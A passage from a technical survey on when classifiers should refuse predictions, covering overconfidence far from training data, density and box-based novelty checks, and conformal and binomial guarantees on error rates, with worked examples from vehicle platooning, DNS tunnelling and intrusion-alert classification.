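*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats the theorem as established, but warns that people often overstate such results and notes that this one is about ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. It applies more naturally to inputs such as time, speed or a faulty sensor's output.

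The theorem also doesn't specify how far away an input has to be. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that predicted class probabilities reach their limiting values only a few years beyond the time points the model received. That result concerns a different kind of model, in which only time grows, but it suggests that such limits can matter at realistic distances.

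*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites Munir and others, who attribute overconfidence far from the training data to ReLUs, and Minderer and others, who found that recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Both findings can be true because calibration metrics average over a test set. A network can have accurate probabilities on ordinary inputs and still be far too confident about inputs unlike any in the test set.

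#### Classifiers whose confidence falls with distance

Not every classifier has this defect. A radial basis function (RBF) network adds up contributions from the training examples, and each contribution fades with distance. Far from all of them, every class score is close to zero and every class gets about the same probability. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

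r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

Here γ sets how quickly the contributions fade, and A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.05, the distance is 2.16. Beyond that distance, the classifier's confidence is at most 55%, so a classifier with an ordinary confidence threshold refuses the input. Hein and colleagues described getting a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

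They also tried to remove the overconfidence through training. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised any confidence in a class on those images. Networks trained this way were still highly confident about some images close to the noise. In a stronger version, they therefore altered each noise image, within a fixed limit, to make the network as confident as possible before applying the penalty. They report that this greatly reduced confidence on noise and also lowered it on unrelated photographs, with about the same error rate on the original task. But this is an experimental result, and the network may still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs that don't resemble the training noise.

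### A second threshold, on density

Dubuisson and Masson proposed a more direct remedy in 1993. Their rule keeps the ambiguity threshold and adds another on how common inputs like this one are overall. With safe cases making up a share p of the total, the overall density is

f(x) = p·f_S(x) + (1 − p)·f_U(x),

and the rule refuses any input for which f(x) is too low.

In the two-class example from the previous section, suppose the designer is willing to let this check refuse 1% of ordinary inputs. The density threshold is then 0.013, so the system refuses every input below −3.33 or above 3.33. Combined with Chow's rule at a threshold of 0.2, the system accepts predictions only where |x| is between 0.69 and 3.33. It refuses the reading of 8, where the density is about one three-billionth of the density threshold.

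On ordinary inputs, the extra check lowers coverage from 66.6% to 65.6% and raises selective risk from 6.8% to 6.9%, because it refuses some of the classifier's most reliable predictions. All of its benefit comes from abnormal inputs, which an ordinary calibration set doesn't contain, so a designer can't choose the density threshold by looking for errors in that set. The designer has to decide how many needless refusals are tolerable, or use a separate collection of abnormal inputs.

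The example also assumes that the density is known. With complex inputs, designers have to estimate it, often with a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training data. Hein and colleagues cite two studies in which such models gave high densities to inputs from outside that distribution.

#### Four cases

The two thresholds divide inputs into four groups.

| | Many training examples nearby | Few or none nearby |
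|---|---|---|
| **Far from the boundary** | Accept the prediction. | Refuse as novel, however high the score. |
| **Near the boundary** | Refuse as ambiguous. Another measurement may help, but more examples of the same kind won't. | Refuse as novel. The classes may not overlap here at all, and a few labelled examples could move the boundary a long way. |

A rule based only on distance from the boundary gets the top right cell wrong. Refusing predictions there can discard correct ones, though. Gu and Easwaran point out that a classifier may, by luck, be right about every input in a nearly empty region. Without examples from that region, nobody can check whether it is.

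Varshney recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a person. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney and Alemzadeh see no option for systems that have to act within milliseconds except a mechanism that stops the operation in a reasonable way, like the dead man's switch on a train.

### Scoring regions by their training data

Gu and Easwaran divide the input space into boxes and score each box by how much training data it holds, rather than estimating a smooth density. To find the boxes, they imagine artificial points spread evenly over the space and train a decision tree to tell real examples from artificial ones. The tree splits the space on one feature at a time, with each split chosen to separate crowded areas from empty ones. The number of artificial points in a box depends only on its size, so the program never has to generate them. It stops splitting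 a box when the real examples inside are spread roughly evenly.

Each box R then gets the score

S(R) = Σ w_i · n / (n + s_i·E).

Here n is the number of training examples in the box, s_i is the share of feature i's range that the box covers, and w_i is that feature's importance. Gu and Easwaran set the constant E to the total number of training examples divided by the number of features. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two equally important features, so E is 500. A box that covers half of one feature's range and a tenth of the other scores 0.48 if it holds 100 examples and 0.06 if it holds five.

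The rule accepts a prediction only if the classifier's confidence and the box score both exceed their thresholds. It was tested on a robot-navigation task with 24 sensors and on breast cancer diagnosis. The table shows, for some settings, what happened to predictions that had passed the confidence threshold. The Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that averages over many possible functions.

| Task and classifier | Share that also passed the box threshold | Error rate of those | Error rate of the rest |
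|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, neural network | 55% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Robot, SVM | 56% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Robot, Gaussian process | 52% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 75% | 8.4% | 17.9% |

Gu and Easwaran call the relationship between score and accuracy strong, which seems overstated for the robot's neural network, where refusing 45% of its confident predictions only reduced the error rate from 7.5% to 7.0%. For the SVM, the benefit disappeared when they raised the box threshold to 0.9. The breast cancer result is much better, since the refused quarter had twice the error rate of the rest. In both tasks the test cases came at random from the same dataset as the training cases, so few can have been truly novel, and the results are weak evidence of how the score would perform with a broken sensor or in a new environment.

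People can read the boxes, so an engineer can see that there are few examples at, say, high speed and short distance, and collect more. But Gu and Easwaran define the space by the lowest and highest values in the dataset. A standard tree would put a platoon at 130 km/h into the same box as one at 90 km/h and give it the same score, so the system also needs a simple check that each feature is within its known range.

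### Distances that still measure the boundary

Some methods use distances to training examples or class averages without detecting novelty. *A Geometric Method for Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Real-time* (Chouraqui, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) takes the distance from a new input to the nearest training example with any other label, subtracts the distance to the nearest example with the predicted label, and halves the result to get what it calls fast-separation. If the distance is 6 to the nearest example with another label and 2 to the nearest with the predicted label, fast-separation is 2, and any input less than 2 away from this one is still closest to an example with the predicted label.

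They then convert this number into a probability. On held-out data, they record how often predictions with each separation value are correct and fit a curve that never falls as separation grows. This standard calibration technique is called isotonic regression, and designers normally apply it to the classifier's own confidence.

Chouraqui and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets with three types of classifier. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For a random forest on German traffic signs, the error was 0.37% with fast-separation and 0.81% with the best competing method. For a neural network on clothing images, the errors were 0.79% and 0.84%, a difference within the margin of error. On a laptop, the method handled 22 to 47 images per second on four datasets and about seven on the fifth. It needs access to the whole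 training set.

These are good results for ordinary inputs, but the method has the flaw that Varshney described. With one safe example at 1 and one unsafe example at −1, an input at 2 is 1 away from the safe example and 3 from the unsafe one, so its fast-separation is 1. An input at 100 is 99 and 101 away, so its fast-separation is also 1 and it gets the same confidence. The exact version of the measure is worse because it equals the distance to the midpoint between the examples, which rises from 2 to 100. The fix takes little extra computation because the program has already computed the distance to the nearest example with the predicted label. That distance is 1 for the first input and 99 for the second, so the program could refuse the second by setting a separate limit on it.

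In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) use distance to a class centroid, which is the average of the network's output probabilities, not its inputs, over correct predictions for that class. For each class, they set the threshold at the distance of the wrong prediction closest to the centroid, and refuse anything at that distance or farther. On a set of handwritten digits and a set of small photographs, only 0.04% of correct test predictions were beyond the threshold. They expect the predictions within it to be 100% accurate.

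That would be an extraordinary result, but the distances appear to be from the centroid of the true class, and nobody knows the true class when the system is in use. Wrong predictions in their digit table are up to 1.40 from the centroid. A prediction can be at most about 0.95 from the centroid of the class it favours, which happens when the network spreads its probability evenly over all ten digits. A confident error is about 1.41 from the centroid of the true class.

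In use, the system would have to measure distance to the centroid of the predicted class. Their thresholds of about 0.7 would then accept nearly every prediction with a probability above one half, including confident errors. The method would also miss novel inputs like those Hein and colleagues describe, because when a network is almost certain of one class, its output is close to that class's centroid.

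### Comparing training with expected use

All the methods so far look only at the training data. A proposal for "conservative classifiers" also takes into account which inputs the designer expects in use. Let p_train(x) be the probability of input x in training and p_test(x) its expected probability in use. The rule accepts a prediction with probability

min(1, d · p_train(x) / p_test(x)),

where d is a limit that the designer chooses. Inputs that will be much more common in use than in training are therefore the ones it mostly refuses.

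Suppose heavily loaded lorries make up 1% of the training manoeuvres but will make up 20% in use. A classifier with a 1% error rate in training might be wrong about every lorry, and its error rate in use would then be 20%. With d = 2, the rule accepts a random tenth of the lorry predictions, so at most 2% of all inputs are both accepted and wrong. In general, the accepted-and-wrong rate in use is at most d times the error rate in training, wherever the errors are, provided the correct labels don't change.

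This guarantee covers novel conditions, but it depends on an accurate forecast of them. If the forecast leaves out a certain sensor fault, the rule offers no protection against it. Harmless differences can also cause refusals. If each input includes the date, every new input differs from the training data and the rule refuses almost everything. The rule also still accepts some lorry predictions at random, which would be hard to defend after a crash.

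### Choosing the distance

Except for the last method, these checks depend heavily on how distance is measured. For example, the platoon's training data include a manoeuvre at 80 km/h with a 5-metre gap. One new manoeuvre has the same gap but a speed of 90 km/h, and another has the same speed but a 15-metre gap. In these units, both are 10 away from the training example, although the first is within the training range and the second is well outside it. If the designer measures speed in metres per second, the first distance shrinks to 2.8 and the second stays at 10. Dividing each feature by the width of its training range (80 km/h for speed and 5 metres for the gap) gives distances of 0.125 and 2, which fit the situation better.

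Rescaling treats every feature as equally important, but many aren't, so an unusual value of an irrelevant feature can cause an unnecessary refusal. Gu and Easwaran use importance weights to address this, but acknowledge that precise weights are hard to get and that a feature may matter in one part of the space and not in another. A density threshold also depends on how features are represented, since replacing a feature with its logarithm can change which inputs have the lowest density. The ratio in the conservative rule stays the same because the change affects both densities equally.

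More features make distances less informative. Suppose an input has d independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1. The squared distance between two random inputs averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). If one sensor breaks and reports a value of 8, the average squared distance from the training examples rises by 63. With two features, the average without the fault is 4 and the standard deviation is 4, so the fault is obvious. With 900 features, as in a 30-by-30-pixel grey image, the average is 1,800 and the standard deviation is 85, so an increase of 63 is within the ordinary variation. Neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent, which probably explains why Chouraqui and colleagues still got useful distances from images of about this size.

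Dividing the space into boxes also gets harder. With ten intervals for each of the robot's 24 sensors, there would be 10²⁴ boxes, nearly all of them empty. Gu and Easwaran's tree avoids this by using large boxes, but these give little information about any particular point inside them.

Designers can instead measure density in a network's internal representation, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the input. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts the responses of single cells, does this using a theorem from an earlier model called NatPN. The theorem uses the same regions as the ReLU proof. As the input to a ReLU network grows in almost any direction, its internal representation also grows without limit, and the estimated density there falls to zero. A density check therefore works because of the same growth that makes the softmax overconfident.

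The theorem requires the linear map in each region to have independent rows and the density function to be smooth enough. It also describes only the limit, so a moderately unusual input may still get a high density. In addition, a representation smaller than the input has to discard some information. If a novel input differs from the training data only in that information, it gets the same density as an ordinary input, and the check accepts it.

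## Safety regions with guarantees from calibration data

Chow's rule needs class probabilities and a density check needs densities, but designers can only estimate these. A calibration set can support a guarantee without accurate values for either. If a rule makes few errors on enough held-out labelled examples, it will probably make few errors on new inputs from the same source, even if the classifier's probabilities are poor. Several methods use this to set a threshold with a stated limit on errors. They don't all limit the same error rate, and some of the limits are much weaker than they look.

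### Counting unsafe examples

Carlevaro and colleagues call the region in their platoon study a probabilistic safety region. Their algorithm works with any classifier that gives a safety score h(x):

1. Choose a risk level ε and a failure probability δ, and collect n calibration examples.
2. Choose a whole number r that satisfies the condition below.
3. Compute the safety scores of the unsafe calibration examples and sort them from highest to lowest.
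4. Use the r-th highest score as the threshold, and accept "safe" only for inputs that score above it.

The rule therefore wrongly accepts r − 1 of the calibration examples. If the calibration set contains fewer than r unsafe examples, the rule accepts every input.

The theorem assumes that the calibration examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future inputs. The condition on r is

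Σ C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n − i) ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to r − 1.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of future inputs are both unsafe and inside the region.

The sum is the probability of fewer than r heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Let q be the score for which exactly a share ε of all inputs are unsafe and score above q. The threshold is too low only if it falls below q, which happens only if fewer than r calibration examples are unsafe and score above q. Each example has probability ε of being one of these, so the sum gives the probability of failure.

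A simple choice is to set r to εn/2, rounded up. This satisfies the condition when

n ≥ (7.47/ε) · ln(1/δ).

With ε at 5% and δ at one in a million, the formula gives about 2,064 examples and r = 52. Halving ε doubles the number of examples, whereas δ has to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million to double it.

The formula is conservative. With 2,064 examples and r = 52, the exact failure probability is about five in a billion, and the condition allows r to be as high as 60. If r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest-scoring unsafe example, 270 examples are enough. All three rows of the table have the same guarantee. They apply these choices to the earlier two-class example, where safe and unsafe cases are equally common and scatter around +1 and −1.

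| Calibration examples | r | Average accepted-and-wrong rate | Safe cases accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 1 | 0.4% | about 33% | about 2% |
| 2,064 | 52 | 2.5% | about 64% | about 7% |
| 2,064 | 60 | 2.9% | about 67% | about 8% |

The average accepted-and-wrong rate is r/(n + 1), so with more calibration examples the designer can use more of the 5% allowance and accept more safe cases. But the selective risk in the last two rows already exceeds 5%, although the rule uses only a little over half of its allowance. The rule is also far from meeting the stricter condition of an ε-safe decision region, which applies to each input separately, because an input right at the threshold in the second row has about a 22% chance of being unsafe.

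#### Choosing among several models

The guarantee holds for a badly chosen classifier as well as a good one, but the bad one's region may contain hardly any safe inputs. Designers therefore want to try several models and keep the one with the most useful region. However, a model may look good on the calibration set only by chance.

Carlevaro and colleagues handle this by multiplying the failure probability by the number of models, m. All m regions then satisfy the limit at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the designer can use the same calibration set to pick any of them. They suggest choosing the region that contains the most safe calibration examples. In the sample-size formula, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(m/δ), which raises the requirement from 2,064 examples to about 2,390 for nine models and about 3,100 for a thousand. The designer has to fix the list of models before looking at the calibration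 data, because any model added afterwards may have been chosen to fit that data.

### Two ways to meet the limit without doing anything useful

This guarantee limits only the accepted-and-wrong rate, as explained in the first section, so an empty region meets any limit, and a small region can meet the limit even if half of the inputs inside it are unsafe.

The algorithm can also meet the limit by accepting every input. Suppose 2% of all manoeuvres end in a collision and ε is 5%. About 41 of the 2,064 calibration examples are then unsafe, which is fewer than 52, so the algorithm accepts everything. The guarantee still holds, because at most 2% of manoeuvres can be both accepted and unsafe, but the classifier no longer affects which inputs are accepted. This is a practical problem because serious hazards are usually rare. The limit has an effect only when ε is well below the share of unsafe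 cases.

A designer can avoid this by letting n count only the unsafe calibration examples. The same argument then limits the share of unsafe cases that the rule accepts. This limit doesn't depend on how common unsafe cases are, and accepting everything no longer satisfies it, though an empty region still does. The calibration set must be much larger, however. If 2% of manoeuvres are unsafe, the designer needs about 103,000 examples to get 2,064 unsafe ones, or about 13,500 to get the minimum of 270.

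### The platooning simulation

Carlevaro and colleagues tested the method on their 20,000 simulated braking manoeuvres by platoons of four to nine vehicles. They trained on 3,000 runs. For risk levels of 1%, 5% and 10%, they calibrated on 10,320, 2,064 and 1,032 runs, the sizes the formula gives for a δ of one in a million. In each case r is 52.

They compared three classifiers: an SVM, logistic regression and support vector data description (SVDD), which draws the smallest sphere that contains most of the safe examples. All three transformed the inputs to allow curved boundaries. Each classifier had nine settings, which combined three strengths of a penalty on complex boundaries with three ways of weighting the two classes. The regions differed a lot in size. At a risk level of 1%, safe runs inside the region made up 8% to 23% of the calibration set for the SVM and 23% to 34% for SVDD, depending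 on the settings.

Carlevaro and colleagues also report how often collisions occurred inside each region in the test runs. The reported rate exceeds the risk level in 28 of the 81 combinations. The highest rates for the SVM are 4% at a risk level of 1%, 8% at 5% and 16% at 10%. Carlevaro and colleagues call the trade-off between the guarantee and the region's size good, and their preprint has no discussion of the cases above the risk level.

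An unlucky calibration set can't explain this, because the exact failure probability is no more than about one in a hundred million for each model, and trying nine settings raises it only ninefold. With r = 52, the rates should have been around half the risk level.

A more likely explanation is that the reported figures are shares of the accepted runs, not of all runs. The rule leaves 51 unsafe calibration runs inside each region, and the paper gives the number of safe ones, so we can estimate what each rate should have been.

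| Classifier and risk level | Safe calibration runs in region | Expected share of all runs | Expected share of accepted runs | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, 1% (worst setting) | 825 | 0.5% | 5.8% | 4% |
| SVM, 5% (worst setting) | 518 | 2.5% | 9.0% | 8% |
| SVM, 10% (worst setting) | 357 | 4.9% | 12.5% | 16% |
| SVDD, 5% (typical setting) | 889 | 2.5% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Logistic regression, 1% (typical setting) | 5,373 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
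| Logistic regression, 5% (typical setting) | 909 | 2.5% | 5.3% | 3% |

For the SVM and SVDD, the reported rates are much closer to the expected share of accepted runs. If this reading is right, the theorem held, and the results show how far selective risk can exceed ε. For logistic regression, neither column fits well. A looser limit should also make its region larger, but safe runs in the region make up 52% of the calibration set at the 1% level and only about 44% at the 5% level. Something probably went wrong in the experiment for at least one of those levels.

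Alternatively, the reported rates may be shares of all runs. That would be worse, because it would mean that either the theorem's assumptions didn't hold or the program had an error. On either reading, a designer who took ε as a limit on how often an accepted manoeuvre ends in a collision would have been wrong by a factor of up to four.

### The conformal safety region

A follow-up, *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024), connected the same idea to conformal prediction. It uses the safety score h(x) to measure how strange a label would be for an input. The strangeness is h(x) for the label "unsafe" and −h(x) for "safe", so "unsafe" is a very strange label for an input with a high safety score.

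The designer computes the strangeness of the true label for each of the n calibration examples and sorts the values from lowest to highest. The cut-off s is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For a new input x, the method keeps every label whose strangeness is at most s, so it keeps "safe" if h(x) is at least −s and "unsafe" if h(x) is at most s.

If s is positive, this divides the inputs into three zones:

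- Where h(x) is above s, only "safe" remains. This is the conformal safety region.
- Where h(x) is below −s, only "unsafe" remains.
- In between, both labels remain.

If s is negative, the outer zones have the same form, but neither label remains in the band between them. With this measure of strangeness, a two-label zone and an empty zone can't both exist at the same risk level.

If an unsafe input falls in the safety region, the method has dropped its true label, which conformal prediction does with probability at most ε. So the probability that an input is both unsafe and in the region is also at most ε. This is again the accepted-and-wrong rate, and the limit is usually loose because ε also covers safe inputs mistakenly labeled "unsafe". In the two-class example with ε at 5%, the method refuses inputs between about −0.65 and 0.65. Mistaken "safe" and mistaken "unsafe" predictions each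 make up 2.5% of all inputs. The method accepts 69% of inputs, so selective risk is 7.3%.

#### Why a looser limit can cause more refusals

The sign of s depends on whether ε is above or below the classifier's ordinary error rate, which is 15.9% in the two-class example. When ε is lower, the classifier makes more errors than ε allows, so the method returns both labels near the boundary to avoid some of them. When ε is about equal to the error rate, there are no refusals. When ε is higher, the method has to leave out the true label more often than the classifier makes errors, so it returns no label near the boundary. The method refuses every input between −0.33 and 0.33 both when ε is 9.2% and when it is 25%.

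In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, Li (2026) used large language models to sort alerts from intrusion-detection systems by type of attack, and accepted a prediction only when the conformal method left only one label. One of the models had an error rate of 3.3% on one dataset.

| Risk level ε | Refused | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.1% | 0.1% |
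| 5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

A designer who raised the risk level from 5% to 20% to automate more alerts would have automated fewer. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues noticed in their own tests that two risk levels can produce the same refusal rate, and they recommend the lower one.

With the safety score as the measure of strangeness, empty answers occur only near the decision boundary, where the classes overlap, so they aren't the novelty refusals described in the first section. An input far from all training data usually has a very high or very low score, so it gets exactly one label and the method accepts it. A conformal rule can detect novelty only if its measure of strangeness reflects novelty, for example by using the distance to the nearest training examples.

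#### Detecting DNS tunnels

Carlevaro and colleagues tested the conformal region on detecting tunnelling in the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into numerical ones. In tunnelling, an intruder hides other traffic inside DNS queries, because most networks let DNS traffic through. Each of the 10,000 examples had 12 features: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the query sizes, of the answer sizes and of the delays between query and answer. The researchers used the same three types of classifier as in the platoon study.

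At every risk level from 5% to 50%, the method dropped the true label for no more than that share of the test set. The SVM made fewer of these errors on tunnels than on normal traffic, and SVDD did the opposite, by a margin that grew with the risk level. Only logistic regression had similar error rates for both. These differences between classes are consistent with the theory, which limits only the average error over both classes.

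Carlevaro and colleagues treated "tunnel" as the safe class, reasoning that a detection triggers countermeasures. The limit on unsafe inputs in the region therefore applies to false alarms, where the classifier mistakes normal traffic for a tunnel. This makes the result less useful than it sounds, because the guarantee doesn't separately limit missed tunnels, which are normally the more harmful error.

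#### An average over calibration sets

The basic conformal guarantee has no δ. It limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so it needs only 19 examples when ε is 5%. But the designer has only one calibration set. With the 200 examples Li used, there is about a 45% chance that the long-run rate of dropping the true label is above 5%, and about a 10% chance that it is above 7%. The 2023 algorithm needs more data because it keeps the chance of exceeding ε below δ.

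Li's results show the effect. He tested six language models on three datasets at four risk levels, and repeated each of the 72 combinations with five random calibration sets. In seven combinations, the accepted-and-wrong rate exceeded the risk level for at least one of the five calibration sets.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues add a δ by running the method at a lower risk level,

ε′ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

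This correction is large. The test on spam emails used 500 calibration examples. With that many examples and δ at 5%, the correction is 5.5 percentage points, so the formula can't guarantee any risk level below 5.5%. The exact binomial condition from the 2023 platoon study needs a much smaller correction. With the same 500 examples and the same δ, it guarantees a risk level of 5% if the designer runs the method at about 3.4%.

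### Guarantees on selective risk

Users usually want to know how often accepted predictions are wrong. Under basic conformal prediction, this rate is ε minus the share of empty answers, all divided by the share of single-label answers. The designer can't set it in advance because it depends on how many single-label answers the method gives.

The error rate among single-label answers is easy to estimate without new labels. If the method runs on 1,000 new cases with ε at 5% and gives 850 single-label answers and no empty ones, about 50 of the 850 are wrong, or 5.9%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest plotting this estimate against the refusal rate for every ε and choosing an acceptable combination from the curve. The estimate gets noisy at high risk levels, where there are many empty answers and few accepted ones. If a designer picks the best-looking point on the curve, the estimate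 for that point will also tend to be too low, because the choice was made after seeing the data.

They also state a version with a δ, but it appears to contain a mistake. They run the method at the reduced level ε′ and use ε′ again in the formula for selective risk. Their argument shows only that the total error rate stays below ε, so the formula should use ε. With 2,000 calibration examples, ε at 5% and δ at 5%, the reduced level is 2.3%. If 60% of the answers have a single label and none are empty, their formula limits selective risk to 3.8%, but using ε gives a limit of 8.3%.

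#### Requiring a minimum coverage

Li starts from the problem that a classifier can satisfy the limit by refusing everything. In one training run, a conventional classifier met its target this way, accepting no alerts. Li first took this for a property of the classifier, but withdrew the claim when it didn't recur in any of 20 retrainings.

In a less extreme case that did hold up, one language model accepted only 9.9% of the alerts in one dataset and was wrong on 36.3% of those. This meant that 3.6% of all alerts were both accepted and wrong, which is within the 5% target. Anyone who checked only the guarantee would have approved the system despite its high error rate on the alerts it answered automatically.

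Li solves this by also requiring a minimum coverage. If the accepted-and-wrong rate is at most ε and coverage is at least c, then selective risk is at most ε/c. With ε at 5% and coverage of at least 80%, at most 6.25% of accepted predictions are wrong, and the system correctly classifies at least 75% of all inputs. Li attributes the point that a limit on risk needs an accompanying coverage guarantee to earlier work on selective classification, including a 2017 paper by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv on deep neural networks.

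Checking coverage requires no labels. The designer runs the fixed rule on m new inputs, records the share it accepts and subtracts √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to get a lower bound on coverage. With 1,288 alerts and δ at 10%, the deduction is 3 percentage points. Li required coverage of at least 50%, and 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset passed at a risk level of 5%. The model that accepted a tenth of the alerts failed.

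When coverage is too low, a different threshold can sometimes help. For the three worst cases, Li searched for the highest coverage that any threshold could reach on the test data without exceeding the risk level. In two of them, the conformal threshold was already at or close to that maximum, so the only remedies were a better classifier or a higher risk level. In the third, a search on the calibration set found a threshold that raised coverage from 55% to 60.5%, with an accepted-and-wrong rate of 3.6% on the test data. But a threshold chosen this way no longer has the conformal guarantee, as Li points out about another method that selects its threshold by such a search.

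Li's two guarantees don't combine into one, because the conformal limit holds on average over calibration sets, while the coverage limit holds with probability 1 − δ. For two-class problems, a designer could use the platoon algorithm's limit instead of the conformal one, since it also holds with a stated probability. Selective risk would then be at most ε/c, except with a probability no greater than the sum of the two failure probabilities.

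#### Counting errors among accepted predictions

A more direct method is to count the errors among the accepted predictions. In the first section's example, a rule accepted 800 predictions and 16 were wrong. If the designer fixed the rule before seeing these cases, the number of errors among the 800 follows a binomial distribution. A selective risk above about 3.0% would produce 16 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that selective risk is at most about 3.0%, compared with the observed 2%. To choose freely among ten thresholds tried on the same cases, the designer has to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the limit for this threshold to about 3.7%.

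The direct count usually gives a tighter limit than ε/c. In the two-class example, the platoon algorithm set a threshold using 2,064 examples. If the designer tests that threshold on 2,000 new labelled cases, the rule accepts about 690, of which about 50 are wrong. The direct count then gives a limit of about 9%, while dividing the guaranteed 5% by the lowest plausible coverage gives about 16%. The true selective risk is 7.3%. The direct count is looser when the rule accepts very few cases, since ten accepted predictions without an error only show that selective risk is probably below 26%. A rule that refuses everything correctly gets no limit.

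#### Changing what counts as an error

Li points out that using coarser labels can also lower the reported risk without improving the classifier. The system either accepts or refuses each error, unless the designer uses coarser labels under which it no longer counts as an error. For example, if a classifier confuses two kinds of denial-of-service attack, the error disappears when both are labeled "denial of service". In Li's one test with real subtypes, coarser labels hid only about two errors per 100,000 alerts.

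The effect could be larger elsewhere. If the platoon study set the collision threshold at a gap of 1 metre instead of 2, fewer runs would count as unsafe and the same ε would allow a larger region. How strict a guarantee is therefore depends on how "unsafe" is defined.

### Why new cases have to resemble the calibration set

None of these guarantees requires accurate probabilities, but all assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. The 2023 algorithm and the direct count need independent examples from one distribution. The conformal methods need only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition in which every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. A new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If unsafe cases start to score higher than they did during calibration, more of them pass the threshold, and the method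 does not detect the change.

In the two-class example, the platoon algorithm puts the threshold at about x = 0.64. Suppose the road gets wet and the average unsafe manoeuvre moves from −1 to 0, closer to the safe ones. The rule now accepts 26% of unsafe cases instead of 5%. The share of all cases that are accepted and wrong rises from 2.5% to 13%, although the guaranteed limit is still nominally 5%.

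A change in the share of unsafe cases can do harm even when the limit holds. If the share of unsafe manoeuvres rises from 50% to 90%, with no other change, the accepted-and-wrong rate rises only to 4.5%, but selective risk rises from 7% to 41% because far fewer safe cases are left to accept.

The training data don't have to match the conditions where the classifier will be used, which Carlevaro and colleagues consider one of the main advantages of their approach. A designer could train the platoon classifier in a simulator and calibrate it on real roads, and the guarantee would apply to real roads. If the simulator was unrealistic, the safety region would probably be small, but the guarantee would still hold. If the designer calibrated the threshold in a simulator instead, the guarantee would apply only to that simulator.

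Independence is easy to violate by accident. For example, 2,000 video frames from ten drives contain much less information than 2,000 frames from separate drives, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The formulas would still count them as 2,000 independent examples and give a limit that is too optimistic.

The guarantees are also averages over all inputs, so a small group with a high error rate can go unnoticed. Conformal prediction can calibrate each group separately and give each its own guarantee. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest this for diagnosing Alzheimer's, which affects women about twice as often as men. Each group then needs a full calibration set, and designers have to know the groups in advance. A kind of case missing from the calibration set can't have a group.

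To test what happens when the assumption fails, Li calibrated the system on one dataset and ran it on another. The accepted-and-wrong rate stayed below 5% in all eight trials, but the share of alerts that the system handled correctly ranged from 4% to 100%. The threshold mostly became too strict rather than too permissive. This was lucky, and Li doesn't claim it would happen in general.

#### Checking the error rate while the system runs

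Fresh labels can partly replace the assumption. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps estimating its own recent error rate. The system requests the true labels for a random sample of its N most recent inputs, calculates the error rate in the sample and adds a margin to get an upper limit on the error rate for all N. If the limit exceeds a set threshold, the system stops acting on its predictions and hands cases over, and it may also retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. The margin is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, the limit holds at every point in time despite the repeated checks.

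The labelled sample comes from the same window of inputs that the limit describes, so this guarantee doesn't require current data to resemble past data. It does require a random sample and a steady supply of labels that arrive soon. If 5 out of 250 sampled predictions are wrong, a single check with 95% confidence gives an upper limit of about 4% on the error rate, and a limit that has to hold at all times is higher. In tests on two image benchmarks and one artificial data stream, Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no periods in which their system ran above the error threshold without a fallback.

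The limit applies to inputs already processed, so after a sudden change the system will act on some bad predictions before it hands over. Labels can also be impossible to get for refused cases, so the designer can still check accepted predictions but not always whether the refusals were necessary. If the platoon widens its gaps whenever the classifier refuses a prediction, nobody finds out whether the original gap would have led to a collision.

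## Minimum distance to known unsafe points and to a change of label

The calibration methods above set a threshold on a classifier's score. A designer who has a few dozen recorded failures and no reliable classifier can instead flag any new input that lies too close to a known failure. Another rule does use a classifier, and refuses a prediction if a small change to the input would change the label. Both rules set a minimum distance, but an input can pass one by a wide margin and fail the other.

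### Keeping a distance from recorded failures

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) developed the rule based on distance to known unsafe points for robots whose dangers are hard to write as formulas. A person watches the robot, often in simulation, and stops each run that starts to look unsafe. The robot's state at that moment (for a drone, its position, tilt and velocity) becomes an unsafe example. The safety score h(x) of a new state x is its distance to the nearest unsafe example, and the system raises an alarm when h(x) is at most a cutoff r.

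The cutoff comes from the N unsafe examples themselves:

1. For each unsafe example, measure the distance to the nearest other unsafe example.
2. Sort these N distances from shortest to longest.
3. Compute k = (N + 1)(1 − ε) and round up, where ε is the share of unsafe states the system may miss.
4. Use the k-th distance as r.

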